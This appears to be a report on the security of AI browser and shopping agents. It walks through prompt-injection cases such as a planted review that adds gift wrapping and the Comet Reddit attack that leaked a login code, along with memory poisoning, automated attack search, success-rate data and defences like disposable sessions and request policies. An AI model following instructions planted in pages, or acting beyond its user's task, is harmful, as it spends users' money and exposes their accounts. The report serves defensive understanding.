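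The researchers concluded that the weakness lies mainly in the models and that better prompts or harnesses might not fix it. This limits what users can do through instructions. Telling an agent to put price first helps it choose between listed products, but may not make it keep looking for a hidden "no thanks" link. Schäfer and colleagues found that a model can remove much of the manipulation from a page if that is its only task, so an agent making a purchase may need a separate check for manipulation.

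Later tests are closer to everyday conditions. *SusBench* (2025) uses a browser extension to insert 123 manipulative designs into the live pages of 55 shopping-related sites, and gives agents 313 tasks on them. Inserting the designs keeps the tests repeatable while the rest of the page stays real. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (October 2026) examines misleading evidence by giving each task two versions that differ only in whether the chart is honest or misleading, so the researchers can attribute a different action to the chart. For example, a bar chart of battery life that starts at nine hours makes ten hours look twice as good as nine and a half, though both numbers are true.

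### How sellers adapt their pages

Sellers already write product names and descriptions with search engines in mind, and they can learn from these experiments what to change for agents. An advertiser can replace an image of a button with a real button and describe the offer in text. Blind people who use screen readers would benefit from the same changes. But a seller can also use text that only software reads to give an agent information its user never sees, even without the covert instructions that attackers use to take over an agent.

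Sellers may also change the offer itself. Under the September default, an extra 0.1 in a product's rating improved its odds as much as a price cut of about 25%, so a seller might find it cheaper to chase good reviews, or buy fake ones, than to lower the price. Muse's reported rules give a new brand a reason to raise an unusually low price, since Muse may otherwise discard the product. Rijo concludes that, inside Muse, being well known and appearing in Meta's catalogue now matter more for such a brand than having the lowest price.

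Companies such as Profound sell this kind of analysis to brands. Users have no equivalent, and can't easily tell whether an agent recommended a product because it was good or because its seller had studied the agent. But what sellers learn may quickly go out of date. The top row's advantage changed within a month, and an instruction from the user changed the ranking again.

### What different remedies would secure

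The main proposals for keeping agents on the user's side protect different things:

| Remedy | Data about what the user reads | Which options come first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model on the user's own device | Can stay with the user | Still depends on the model's training and defaults | Slower and less capable |
| An open-source agent | Goes to whoever runs the model | The user can inspect and change the written rules | Sites may refuse it |
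| A choice of vendors | Goes to the vendor the user picks | Depends on that vendor | Users can't easily see which agents are biased |
| A legal duty of loyalty | The vendor may not use it against the user | The vendor must put the user first | A breach is hard to prove |

Running the model on the user's device is the most direct way to address Dash's complaint about data. Dash has a personal language model, trained on Dash's own writing, and would like everyone to have one that they control and that never sends their data anywhere. Ordinary computers still limit this option, and the local model in vom Bruch's test was slow and made mistakes as a result. A local model's preferences also still come from the company that trained it, so it could favour badges and top rows just as much as a model on a server.

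With an open-source agent, anyone can read the program and its written instructions. A rule that puts well-known sellers first would be visible from the start, and a user who disliked it could delete it. Muse's rule is public only through a file that an outside company says it extracted. However, many open-source agents send pages to a commercial model, whose preferences aren't written down and show up only in experiments. An open-source agent also doesn't help at a shop that admits only a few large vendors' agents.

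Competition could discourage vendors from treating their users badly. It works best if people can take their preferences and history to another agent and if shops allow the new agent on their sites. It works poorly against biases that users don't notice, since someone who unknowingly pays $2 too much for earbuds has no reason to switch. Independent testers could help by giving several agents the same products, varying only whether the seller pays a commission, and publishing how the agents' recommendations change.

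A duty of loyalty would address the vendor's incentives directly. The W3C's architecture group already assigns such a duty to browsers and AI agents, but only as a principle of good design. A law could require vendors to disclose commissions and forbid them to let payments affect rankings or to use what they learn about a user against that user. Human agents in the US already owe a similar duty. A buyer's agent who secretly takes a commission from the seller has generally breached it and may have to hand the money to the buyer. Courts do not appear to have decided whether an AI agent's vendor owes its users the same duty.

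Even with such a law, a user would struggle to prove disloyalty from a single purchase, because a preference for familiar shops can protect people from fraud, increase the vendor's commissions, or do both. Regulators would need to see the vendor's instructions and payment records and test the agent on large numbers of choices. The rules would also have to avoid burdening volunteers who publish an open-source agent and earn nothing from it. A duty on Meta would not bind Walmart, which could still choose which earbuds to show Muse.

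## How a web page can take over an agent

A seller who rewrites a product description for AI readers is still trying to sell the user something. An attacker can use prompt injection on the same page to give the agent a different task, which the agent then carries out with the user's logins and payment details.

### Why models confuse content with instructions

The vendor's instructions, the user's request and the page all reach the model in a single input. The harness can label the page's text as outside content, but the labels are text too. The model has learned in training to give them some weight, but no mechanism stops the labeled text from affecting its next action.

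The agent also can't ignore every instruction in a page. A checkout page may require a postcode before it shows delivery dates, and the agent has to enter one to finish the order. The model therefore has to identify which instructions are part of the user's task, and an attacker can write one that appears to be.

Websites have a firmer defence against cross-site scripting, an older attack of this kind. The attacker posts a comment containing a small program, which runs in the browsers of people who open the page. A site can remove or disable code in what visitors post, because code has to follow a fixed grammar. An instruction to an agent is ordinary prose, so it passes through these checks, as *What It Is, Not What It Says* points out.

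The format in which a model receives a page can affect how often it follows instructions injected into that page. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, tested injections from real websites on 13 models asked to summarise a page. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of trials when the page arrived as plain text. In formats that kept some of the page's structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

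### From a product review to an unwanted purchase

Suppose the user is logged in to a shop and again asks the agent for wireless earbuds that cost no more than $50 including delivery. A stranger has posted a review on one of the product pages. After praising the sound in the first half, the stranger addresses AI shopping assistants and claims that every order of these earbuds must include gift wrapping.

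The agent opens the page, and the harness sends the model its accessibility tree. The review appears there as a line of text between the price and a box marked "Add gift wrapping, $3". If the model treats the claim in the review as part of its task, it replies with a command to tick the box. The harness carries out the command, and the shop receives an ordinary request with the user's session cookie. The total rises from $46 to $49, which is still within the limit, so the order passes the agent's final check and the user pays for wrapping they didn't want.

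The reviewer could not change the user's basket directly, but could get the agent to do it. Security engineers call such software a "confused deputy" because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The wrapping costs $3, but the same method could change the delivery address.

Zverev and colleagues describe how an attacker can run a website, post on someone else's, or place text in an advertisement or another embedded frame. Even an honest site operator may not know everything on a page. According to figures in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, third parties supply content or code on 92% of pages, and the median site among the thousand most popular includes 66 third parties.

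### Visible text, hidden text, images and false information

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that 37.8% of the injections it detected used visible text, sometimes in a page's footer. A person who read the whole page might notice this text, but people use agents partly to avoid reading whole pages.

Other attackers hide the text from people. They can give it the same colour as the background, shrink it to zero size, move it off the screen or put it in parts of the HTML that browsers never display. A script can also assemble the text after the page loads, so scanners that check only the original file miss it. A screenshot leaves out most hidden text, while the raw DOM includes nearly all of it. The accessibility tree usually omits elements that the page's code marks as hidden but can keep text that is off the screen.

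Agents that read screenshots are open to attacks through images. The simplest is a picture of text. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also describes WebInject, which computes a small change to a page's appearance that steers an agent towards an action the attacker has chosen. Like the altered advertisements that fooled Tramèr and colleagues' ad detectors, this change needn't contain words. WebInject requires access to the model's internal workings, so it is harder to use against a commercial model whose vendor keeps them secret.

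A page can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. *What It Is, Not What It Says* describes a test in which researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. Comet sometimes filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds, without asking for confirmation. This is deception rather than prompt injection in the strict sense. The fake shop showed a product, a price and a checkout, just as a real one would, so a filter that searches for suspicious commands won't find any. To detect the fraud, the agent has to check something else, such as whether the web address belongs to Walmart.

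### Attacks across logged-in accounts

The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but it doesn't stop an agent from opening the user's webmail as the user would, reading a message and typing its contents into a form on another site. The browser maker Brave called the policy "effectively useless" once an agent follows a page's instructions.

Each account the agent is logged in to gives a successful attacker more to take. A shopping account may hold a saved card and a home address, and a bank account holds money. Access to email can be worse than either, because many services send password-reset links and one-time login codes there. An agent that can read the user's mail may get into accounts that the user never meant it to use. The attacker's page doesn't need to be connected to any of these sites.

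Data can also move between sites through the agent's record of earlier steps. Wang and colleagues describe a user who has the agent process payment details on one site and then visit another. The details remain in the model's input, and an injection on the second site can make the agent write them into a comment or form there. Data can also leak without an attacker. If a page displays another site's content in a frame and the user asks the agent to write a summary in a text box, the agent may copy private information from the frame into the outer page. The team tested five agentic browsers and six models, mostly on pages with invented private data, and found that both kinds of leak were common. Some agents also save memories between tasks, so a poisoned memory can remain after the visit that caused it.

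Researchers demonstrated the basic attack before agentic browsers were on sale. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues named it "indirect" prompt injection, because the attacker reaches the model through something it reads, without chatting with it. They hid instructions in a web page, and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page the user had open, followed them and tried to coax personal details out of the user. Bing Chat could only chat, so the attack still needed the user to type in those details.

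On 20 August 2025, Brave disclosed an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser that used instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. The user asked Comet only to summarise the page, but Comet followed the hidden instructions. It found the user's email address in their Perplexity account and requested a one-time login code. It then opened the user's Gmail, read the code and posted both the address and the code as a reply on Reddit, where the attacker could use them to log in to the Perplexity account.

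Brave had reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July. Perplexity's first fix, two days later, was incomplete. When Brave tested Comet again on 13 August, the demonstrated attack no longer seemed to work. But after publishing its findings, Brave found that Perplexity still had not fully prevented such attacks, and reported the problem again. These events are more than a year old and are weak evidence of how Comet would respond to the same comment today.

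### How common injected pages are

Khodayari and colleagues provide the best count of injections on the public web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of an October 2025 collection by the non-profit archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then checked the matches, partly by hand, to exclude tutorials and news articles. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

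Site operators, not outside attackers, had placed 80.6% of these injections, while comments and other visitor contributions accounted for only 1.8%. In a slightly larger collection that drew on two other sources, about 4,000 injections tried to protect a site's content, 3,000 tried to make AI bots reveal themselves and 1,500 tried to improve somebody's reputation. Many operators therefore use prompt injection for much the same purposes as robots.txt and bot detection. The models rarely complied, so it is an unreliable way to control agents. An agent that reads pages through a browser would also not normally see the roughly 45% of injections on Common Crawl that were in HTTP headers, the technical lines that accompany a page.

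In April 2026, Google published its own survey of Common Crawl, which collects two to three billion pages a month. Google searched for known injection phrases, had its Gemini model classify the matches and then had people review the results. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but Google saw little sign of the more advanced methods that researchers had published. The number of injections classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the counts, so the rise could represent a small number of pages.

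Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, looked for more dangerous cases in data from the company's security products and published its findings in March. It found pages with instructions for agents to buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 through PayPal. One page, a fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses", contained 24 injection attempts aimed at AI systems that review advertisements. The team knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an ad reviewer in real use. Among all the injections it detected, the most common aim was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%). Palo Alto Networks sells protection against these attacks, and its survey doesn't show what share of pages contains them.

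These surveys probably miss some of the places most useful to an attacker. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, such as private messages and email. Searches for known phrases also miss attacks with new wording.

### Attack success rates

AI companies measure resistance to prompt injection by attacking their own models. Some tests give the attacker one attempt, while others allow many and count the attack as successful if any attempt works. An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing how the agent responds, which usually makes the test harder to pass.

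Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. VentureBeat described it in February 2026 as the one AI developer to publish such numbers. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* covers an adaptive attacker, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan on the same model. The Decoder also reported the results for Claude Opus 5 from its system card, the document in which Anthropic describes a model's safety tests:

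| Claude model | Test and defences | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | Same test | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Same test | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.5 | Browser, adaptive attacker, model alone | 100 per test environment | 8.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | Browser, adaptive attacker, improved safeguards | 100 per test environment | 1.4% |
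| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Agent operating a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Same test, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Same test, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | – | 0% |

The tests differ too much to compare every row, but Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 took the same test, and attacks succeeded nearly two-thirds less often against Opus 5. Anthropic also reported that Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injection, including in browsers. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an outside benchmark.

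The zero for browsers is a strong result, but the true rate could be higher. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a model that failed in 2.3% of all scenarios would have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 129. Attackers also choose whichever attacks work best, and after a model's release they can spend longer looking for them than its testers did. A public contest brings in more people with more ideas. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a large contest run by Gray Swan to study these attacks. Their group includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

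The published rates also apply only to the models and products tested. In Gray Swan's 2025 test, attacks succeeded up to 92% of the time against models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Newer models have replaced both, but a user can't assume that an agent built on an older or cheaper model resists attacks as well as Opus 5 does.

### What repeated exposure does to a low rate

A low success rate can still add up. If an agent meets n injections and each has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one works is:

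1 − (1 − p)^n

At 1% per exposure, 100 exposures give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%:

| Chance per exposure | 10 exposures | 100 exposures | 1,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |

The formula assumes that exposures are independent, and often they aren't. In Opus 4.5's results against Gray Swan, the success rate was 4.7% per attempt. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have succeeded at least once in about 99% of cases, but the measured rate was 63%. (The formula also gives 63% for a 1% rate per attempt, but this is a coincidence.) In some scenarios every attempt probably failed, while in others an early attempt succeeded.

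At the rate of injections Khodayari and colleagues found, a user's agent that opened 20 pages a day would take about 1,700 years to meet 100 injected pages. A user who sends an agent only to a few large shops probably faces a small risk, at least until attackers start to target the pages that agents visit most. An agent that reads email is easier to reach, because an attacker can send it as many messages as the mail service lets through.

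An injection success rate that seems safe to each user can still produce a steady number of victims across all of a vendor's users. About 2.5 million people used Muse on a typical day in October. If each user's agent opened 20 pages, the agents would open 50 million pages a day, about 400 of which would contain injections. If 1% of those injections worked, four would succeed every day, though most would be pranks. These figures are only illustrative.

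Attackers can also reuse injections that work. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. Millions of people may use the same model, so an injection that defeats it once could work against many of them until the vendor responds. But if the model recognises an attack, even a thousand copies of it may achieve nothing.

### Why training and filters don't guarantee zero

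Vendors reduce the success rate of these attacks partly by training the model on many pages containing injected instructions and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. They also train it to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the vendor's instructions rank above the user's, and both rank above anything in a page. Vendors also add filters, which may scan a page before the agent reads it or check the agent's output for signs that something has gone wrong.

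In Anthropic's browser test, these defences cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. They helped much less in the test of Opus 4.6, where 57.1% of attacks still succeeded after 200 attempts.

Zverev and colleagues call such defences probabilistic, because they make a bad action less likely but not impossible. A model learns to resist from examples, and an attacker can try wording, languages or images that the examples didn't cover. Software can automate much of this search. In a method called TAP, which Wang and colleagues adapted for agentic browsers, one model writes several versions of an attack and tries them on the target. Another model scores the results, and the next round starts from the best versions. The attacker needs only the target model's responses, not access to its internals. Zverev and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks of this general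 kind repeatedly defeated trained models and filters.

Filters also raise false alarms. When Google searched for typical injection phrases, most matches were harmless, and many came from research papers and articles about prompt injection. At eight injected pages per million, a filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless pages would block about 1,000 of them for every eight injections it could catch. The vendor could make the filter less strict, but then the filter would miss more attacks.

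The companies don't promise a complete solution. Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" when it released Opus 4.5, and OpenAI said the following month that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) likewise describes a threat that keeps changing as agents gain abilities and read more kinds of content. All three statements predate Opus 5, whose results suggest that training can make successful attacks much rarer. But even a model that never mistook a page's text for an instruction could still be deceived by the page, for example into buying a watch from a convincing fake shop.

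## Disposable browser sessions and what they protect

A hijacked agent can do less damage if its browser contains little worth stealing. A disposable session is a fresh browser that software starts for one task and deletes afterwards.

### From a clean start to deletion

If the user wants earbuds, the software first starts a browser from an image, a stored copy of a clean system with no cookies, history or saved passwords. The browser runs inside a container or a virtual machine. A container separates the programs inside it from the rest of the computer, but they still share the core of the computer's operating system. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so it is usually harder for malware to escape from.

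The session then receives the task and only the logins it needs, here the shop account but not the user's email or bank. The agent places the order and returns the result, such as the total and an order number. Finally, the software deletes the browser and the container or virtual machine around it, along with any cookies, downloads and malware.

Developers already use this method for agents that run code. *Planarian* (2026) describes harnesses that create a container from an image, run the agent's commands inside it and remove it when the task ends. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells companies a similar service for browsing. The preview version described in AWS's *Session management* gives each session a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own processor, memory and file resources. Sessions end after 15 minutes by default, but customers can set a different limit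 of up to eight hours. AWS then shuts down the microVM and wipes its memory.

### Isolation and short life

A disposable browser session is isolated, which keeps the agent away from the user's device and from accounts it doesn't need. It is also short-lived, so nothing in the browser lasts until the next task. Many products have only one of these properties.

ChatGPT's cloud browser is isolated from the user's own browser but can keep data for a long time. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the cloud browser runs on a separate computer and doesn't use the open tabs, history, cookies, saved passwords or extensions in the user's own browser. But if the user signs in to a site in the cloud browser, the login stays available for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

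A browser deletes a private window's cookies and history when the user closes it, but the window runs on the user's own computer and provides little isolation. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that a private window doesn't keep an agent out of the user's accounts if the agent's extension and the logins are still available there. The handbook recommends a separate browser profile with only the accounts the task requires, no unlocked password manager and no unrelated tabs. Unlike a private window's data, the profile remains until somebody deletes it.

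Some agents need the user's existing browser. *GapLeak* (2026) distinguishes agents that open a dedicated browser from those that work as an extension in the user's current session or as an overlay on the page. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the app's browser keeps its own cookies and logins, while OpenAI's Chrome extension can use the user's existing profile and open tabs.

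Before OpenAI closed Atlas, the browser also had a logged-out agent mode. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent in this mode did not use the browser's existing cookies and could not log in to an account without the user's specific approval. The agent still ran on the user's computer, but whether logged in or logged out, Atlas stopped it from downloading files, installing extensions or opening other applications.

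| Arrangement | What it shares with the user's normal browser | What it leaves out | What remains after the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private window | The device, network address and browser program, plus any extensions the user allows | Existing cookies and logins | Downloaded files |
| Separate profile | The device, network address and browser program | The main profile's cookies, logins and history | Everything, until someone deletes the profile |
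| Logged-out agent mode in Atlas | The device, network address and browser program | Existing cookies and logins | The conversation with ChatGPT |
| Remote virtual machine | Usually none of the browser's data | The device, network address, cookies and logins | Cookies and logins, unless the vendor deletes the machine |

Limiting what the agent shares with the user's browser seems to help in practice. Mugglehead reports on a university study that found weaknesses in Atlas, Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet that could let a malicious site get around the same-origin policy. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions generally resisted attacks better.

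### Which threats each property reduces

| Threat | Effect of isolation | Effect of short life |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | Keeps it off the user's device, unless it escapes or the user opens an infected download | Deletes it with the browser |
| Stolen cookies | Exposes only the logins used in the session | Leaves no old cookies to steal, but doesn't cancel one that a thief has copied |
| Tracking | Keeps the visit separate from the user's normal cookies | Stops cookies from linking one task to the next |
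| Poisoned memory | Little effect if the agent uses the memory in the user's account | Helps only if the software also deletes the memory |
| Leaks of data supplied for the task | Protects other data, but not what the agent needs | None once the data has left |
| Harmful actions inside an account | Limits which accounts the agent can reach | None, because the site keeps the result |

Deleting a cookie from the browser does not normally end the login on the site's server, so an attacker who copied the cookie during the task may be able to use it until the login expires. The software should therefore log out of the site before deleting the browser, although this may not invalidate every copy. A site can also track a user across fresh browsers if the user logs in to the same account each time.

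Disposable sessions do little to stop an agent from leaking data supplied for the task. An agent that orders earbuds needs the delivery address, so isolation cannot keep that from the agent. If a malicious page gets the agent to type the address into another site's form, deleting the browser afterward won't retrieve it.

An agent can also leak such data without an attacker. *AgentTell* (2026) studies how an agent's ordinary actions on one website can reveal private information it learned on another, even when the task doesn't require disclosure and the user has forbidden it. For example, an agent that has read a patient's medical records might choose a "diabetic" filter while shopping for groceries.

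Using a separate session for each site could prevent some of these leaks, but only if the harness also kept information from the first site out of the model's input on the second. That wouldn't work for tasks that need information from both, such as comparing a bill with a bank statement.

The effects of harmful actions inside an account also outlast the session. In an example from *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a user asks an agent to read an update about billing exports and summarise the next steps. Someone has planted a note on the page with a claim that an access review is holding up the work and an instruction to choose the default positive option. A link leads to a consent page on another origin, where the agent can authorise access that the user never mentioned. If the service stores that approval, the access will remain authorised after the software deletes the browser.

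*Planarian* counts outside services as part of an agent's environment state, along with the files and programs on the agent's machine. Removing a container deletes the files and programs but doesn't cancel an order or unsend a message. Moving the agent to another machine doesn't reduce what it can do in an account either. Meng and colleagues note that the threat is the same whether the agent runs beside the browser or elsewhere. In the earlier example, where a fake review makes an agent add gift wrapping, the shop would receive the same order from a disposable session.

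In an August 2026 demonstration at Black Hat USA, a security conference in Las Vegas, Zenity Labs took over Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot Edge, according to Notebookcheck. One attack sent spam to a user's WhatsApp contacts (OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026)). A fresh browser could not have sent those messages through the user's account unless the user had logged in to WhatsApp there for the task.

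### When isolation fails

Isolation can also be weaker than its vendor claims. AWS described the sandbox mode of Code Interpreter, a tool in which agents run programs, as providing "complete isolation with no external access". In September 2025, the security company BeyondTrust told AWS that programs in the sandbox could still look up the network addresses of websites. BeyondTrust (2026) later demonstrated that an attacker who got code running there could hide data in the lookups and receive commands in the replies.

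AWS introduced a fix in November 2025 but withdrew it, and in December decided to change the documentation instead. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS fixed the problem in April. Unit 42 independently found the same problem and advised developers to treat a sandbox as a boundary rather than an absolute guarantee.

These findings concern a tool for running code, so they don't show that data could leave AWS's browser service in the same way. But Code Interpreter also used a separate microVM for each session, and deleting the microVM afterwards would not have recovered data that had already left. The damage depended partly on what the sandbox could access. BeyondTrust found that the default role in an AWS starter kit could read all the files a customer stored in Amazon's S3 service. A sandbox with access to only one folder could have leaked much less.

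### The "Tainted Memories" report

Six days after Atlas launched in October 2025, the browser security company LayerX reported an attack it called "Tainted Memories", which could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps about a user for later conversations. The attack relied on cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes the browser send a request, with the user's session cookie, to another site where the user is logged in.

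In LayerX's account, someone logged in to ChatGPT clicks a malicious link, and the page sends a forged request that adds instructions to ChatGPT's memory without the user noticing. The next time the user asks ChatGPT for help, it retrieves those instructions and may follow them. In LayerX's demonstration, ChatGPT wrote a program that would fetch more code from the attacker's server.

The memory belongs to the user's account, so the instructions would, according to LayerX, follow the user to other browsers and computers. LayerX considered Atlas users particularly exposed because the browser kept them logged in to ChatGPT by default. In LayerX's test of 103 malicious pages, Atlas stopped six (5.8%), while Chrome stopped 47% and Microsoft Edge 53%.

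OpenAI told the news site CSO Online that it could not reproduce the attack and did not believe Atlas was vulnerable to it. The company had seen no evidence of attempts to use it against real users. LayerX withheld the technical details so that attackers could not copy the method, but this also made its claim harder to check. The report is therefore weak evidence that Atlas had this flaw.

Whether or not LayerX was right, there is a wider risk that a poisoned memory outlasts the visit that caused it. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) explains that an agent's short-term memory covers only the current session, but the agent can retrieve long-term memory in later sessions.

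A disposable browser could have blocked the attack LayerX described if the user had opened the malicious page there without logging in to ChatGPT, because the forged request would have carried no session cookie. But once the attacker's instructions were in the account's memory, deleting the browser would not have removed them. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy*, Atlas kept cookies, browser memories and ChatGPT memories separately, and users had to manage each one.

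A disposable session leaves nothing for later tasks only if the agent doesn't save long-term memories or the software deletes them. This is somewhat inconvenient for users, because the agent won't remember their clothing size or favourite shops. A vendor could reduce the inconvenience by keeping the preferences a user entered and discarding whatever the agent saved from web pages.

### Repeated logins and the vendor's copy of them

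A clean browser has to log in again for each task that needs an account, and the user may have to enter a code from their phone. In February 2026, AWS added saved profiles that keep cookies between sessions. This cut set-up time "from minutes to tens of seconds" for companies running hundreds or thousands of sessions a day, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports browser profiles* (2026). At 1,000 sessions a day, cutting set-up from two minutes to 30 seconds would save a total of 25 hours of waiting each day.

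A saved profile also brings back cookies that a disposable session would have deleted. AWS offers a read-only mode, which should prevent a session from saving anything harmful to the profile that the next session loads. An attacker who takes over the agent could still use the saved login during the session.

OpenAI also gave up some protection for convenience. At launch, its cloud browser worked only on public pages and stopped if a site required a login or payment (OpenAI). On 25 August 2026, the company added a sign-in form. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reports that OpenAI listed Plus and Pro as the plans for this feature.

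The form sends the username and password directly to the remote browser. OpenAI says the model can't see them and ChatGPT doesn't store them. Before the form appears, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the site's address. These precautions protect the password, but the remote browser keeps the session cookie after the user signs in. Notebookcheck points out that someone with this cookie can enter the account without the password or a second login code.

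H Company, which makes agents that operate computers, lets customers supply logins in two ways. A vault provides individual passwords when the agent fills in a login form, while a profile restores a browser's whole logged-in state. The vault exposes fewer accounts if the customer chooses its contents carefully. With either method, the agent can act in any account it enters, and if the browser is remote, the user has to trust the company that runs the machine with access to that account.

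### Missing evidence and start-up time

Deleting a browser session can make an incident harder to investigate. If an agent orders earbuds and they arrive with gift wrapping the user didn't request, the user may need a record of the pages the agent read and the buttons it pressed. The shop has only the order and its own server logs.

OpenAI's earlier remote agent, since withdrawn, shows how a vendor can keep private data without giving a business customer a full record of what the agent did. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the compliance logs available to business customers included conversations but not the agent's individual actions. Screenshots stayed in the conversation history after the remote browser closed. They remained there until the user deleted the chat, and OpenAI could then take up to 90 days to erase them.

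The software can export a record before it deletes the session. *AgentS4D* (2026), a test of risks in workplace agents, starts a new container for each run. Before removing it, the test software saves the agent's work, a trace of its actions and receipts from the services it used. AWS's preview version let customers record network traffic and browser logs in their own storage, and kept session data for 30 days. These records may contain private messages or login details, so someone has to protect and eventually delete them.

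Starting the machine usually takes much less time than logging in. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a microVM that runs code and starts in less than 200 milliseconds. A browser needs more time to open and load its first page, but a few extra seconds matter little in a task that takes several minutes.

### Fresh browsers that look like bots

Sites may also reject a clean browser because it has no history. Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, built login pages with common bot checks and sent agents to them from different browsers. One check was Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which gives each visit a score between 0 and 1 without showing a puzzle. Another was an invisible version of Cloudflare's Turnstile. The table covers two of the agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, with 20 attempts for each combination. "Rejected" means that none got through, and "admitted"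 means that at least 18 did:

| Browser | reCAPTCHA v3, both agents | Turnstile, Browser Use | Turnstile, Skyvern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's default automated browser | Rejected | Admitted | Rejected |
| Chrome private window | Rejected | Admitted | Admitted |
| New Chrome profile with a new Google account | Rejected | Admitted | Admitted |
| Long-used Chrome profile and Google account | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |

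The agents and the task stayed the same, so the difference in reCAPTCHA results came from the browser and account. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the Google account's age from that of the cookies and history in the long-used profile, so someone who has used a browser for years but avoids Google accounts might still get a low score.

Ousat and colleagues also looked for four kinds of bot check on the landing pages of about 350,000 popular sites. They found reCAPTCHA v3 on roughly 7% of those pages. The share of sites using it is probably higher, because many put these checks only on login or checkout pages. A site doesn't always refuse a visitor with a low score, since it can set its own threshold or ask for another proof of identity.

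A user who chooses a fresh browser for safety may therefore have trouble reaching the shop. An agent in the user's everyday profile gets in, but it also has access to many more accounts. If a site blocks the cloud browser, OpenAI advises users to try another site or open the page in their own browser.

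## Limiting what an agent can do during a session

An agent that works in the user's everyday browser profile can use every account the user has logged in to there. Even if its task is to buy earbuds, it can still delete email or send money. It can also carry information from one account to another, which the same-origin policy doesn't prevent.

Security engineers have long tried to follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving each program only the powers its task requires. In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed four ways to apply this principle to agents. Each puts checks outside the model that drives the agent, so the checks can block an action even if an instruction in a web page fools the model into attempting it.

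A simple task shows how the four differ. GitLab is a site where programmers store code and discuss problems with it on pages called issues. The user asks the agent to open an existing issue and post the comment "we are working on it". A stranger has left a comment there telling AI agents to create an access token, a key that would let the stranger into the user's projects.

### Checking requests instead of clicks

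A rule about clicks would achieve little, because a click's effect depends on the page. An agent can also easily get around a block on a single command. When Meng and colleagues stopped an agent from going directly to Hacker News, it could still get there by searching for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result.

CELLMATE is a browser extension that checks each HTTP request before it leaves the browser. Each site publishes an "agent sitemap" that matches requests to the actions they perform. In CELLMATE's example sitemap for Amazon, loading the basket page is "ViewCart" and submitting an order is "PlaceOrder".

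Each policy is a short file with a name, a description, which of these actions it covers and an effect, which can be "allow", "deny" or "condition". A conditional policy also names a small function and the values it needs. For the earbuds, the policy "purchase_amount_leq" would apply to PlaceOrder with a "maxAmount" of 50. CELLMATE reads the total from the checkout page and refuses the order if it exceeds $50. It would stop a purchase of $46 earbuds with $6 delivery even if the agent missed the delivery charge. A counter can also limit the agent to one order, which prevents it from placing two orders of $49 each.

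A language model picks the policies for each task, and the user confirms them before the agent starts. The model receives only the user's request and the policies' descriptions, so the pages the agent visits cannot influence it. In a test of 209 tasks, three models each picked exactly the right policies at least 94% of the time for shops, travel sites and code-hosting sites. They made more mistakes with values such as price limits, getting everything right in 26 to 31 of the 32 shopping tasks that needed them, so the user should check these values before confirming.

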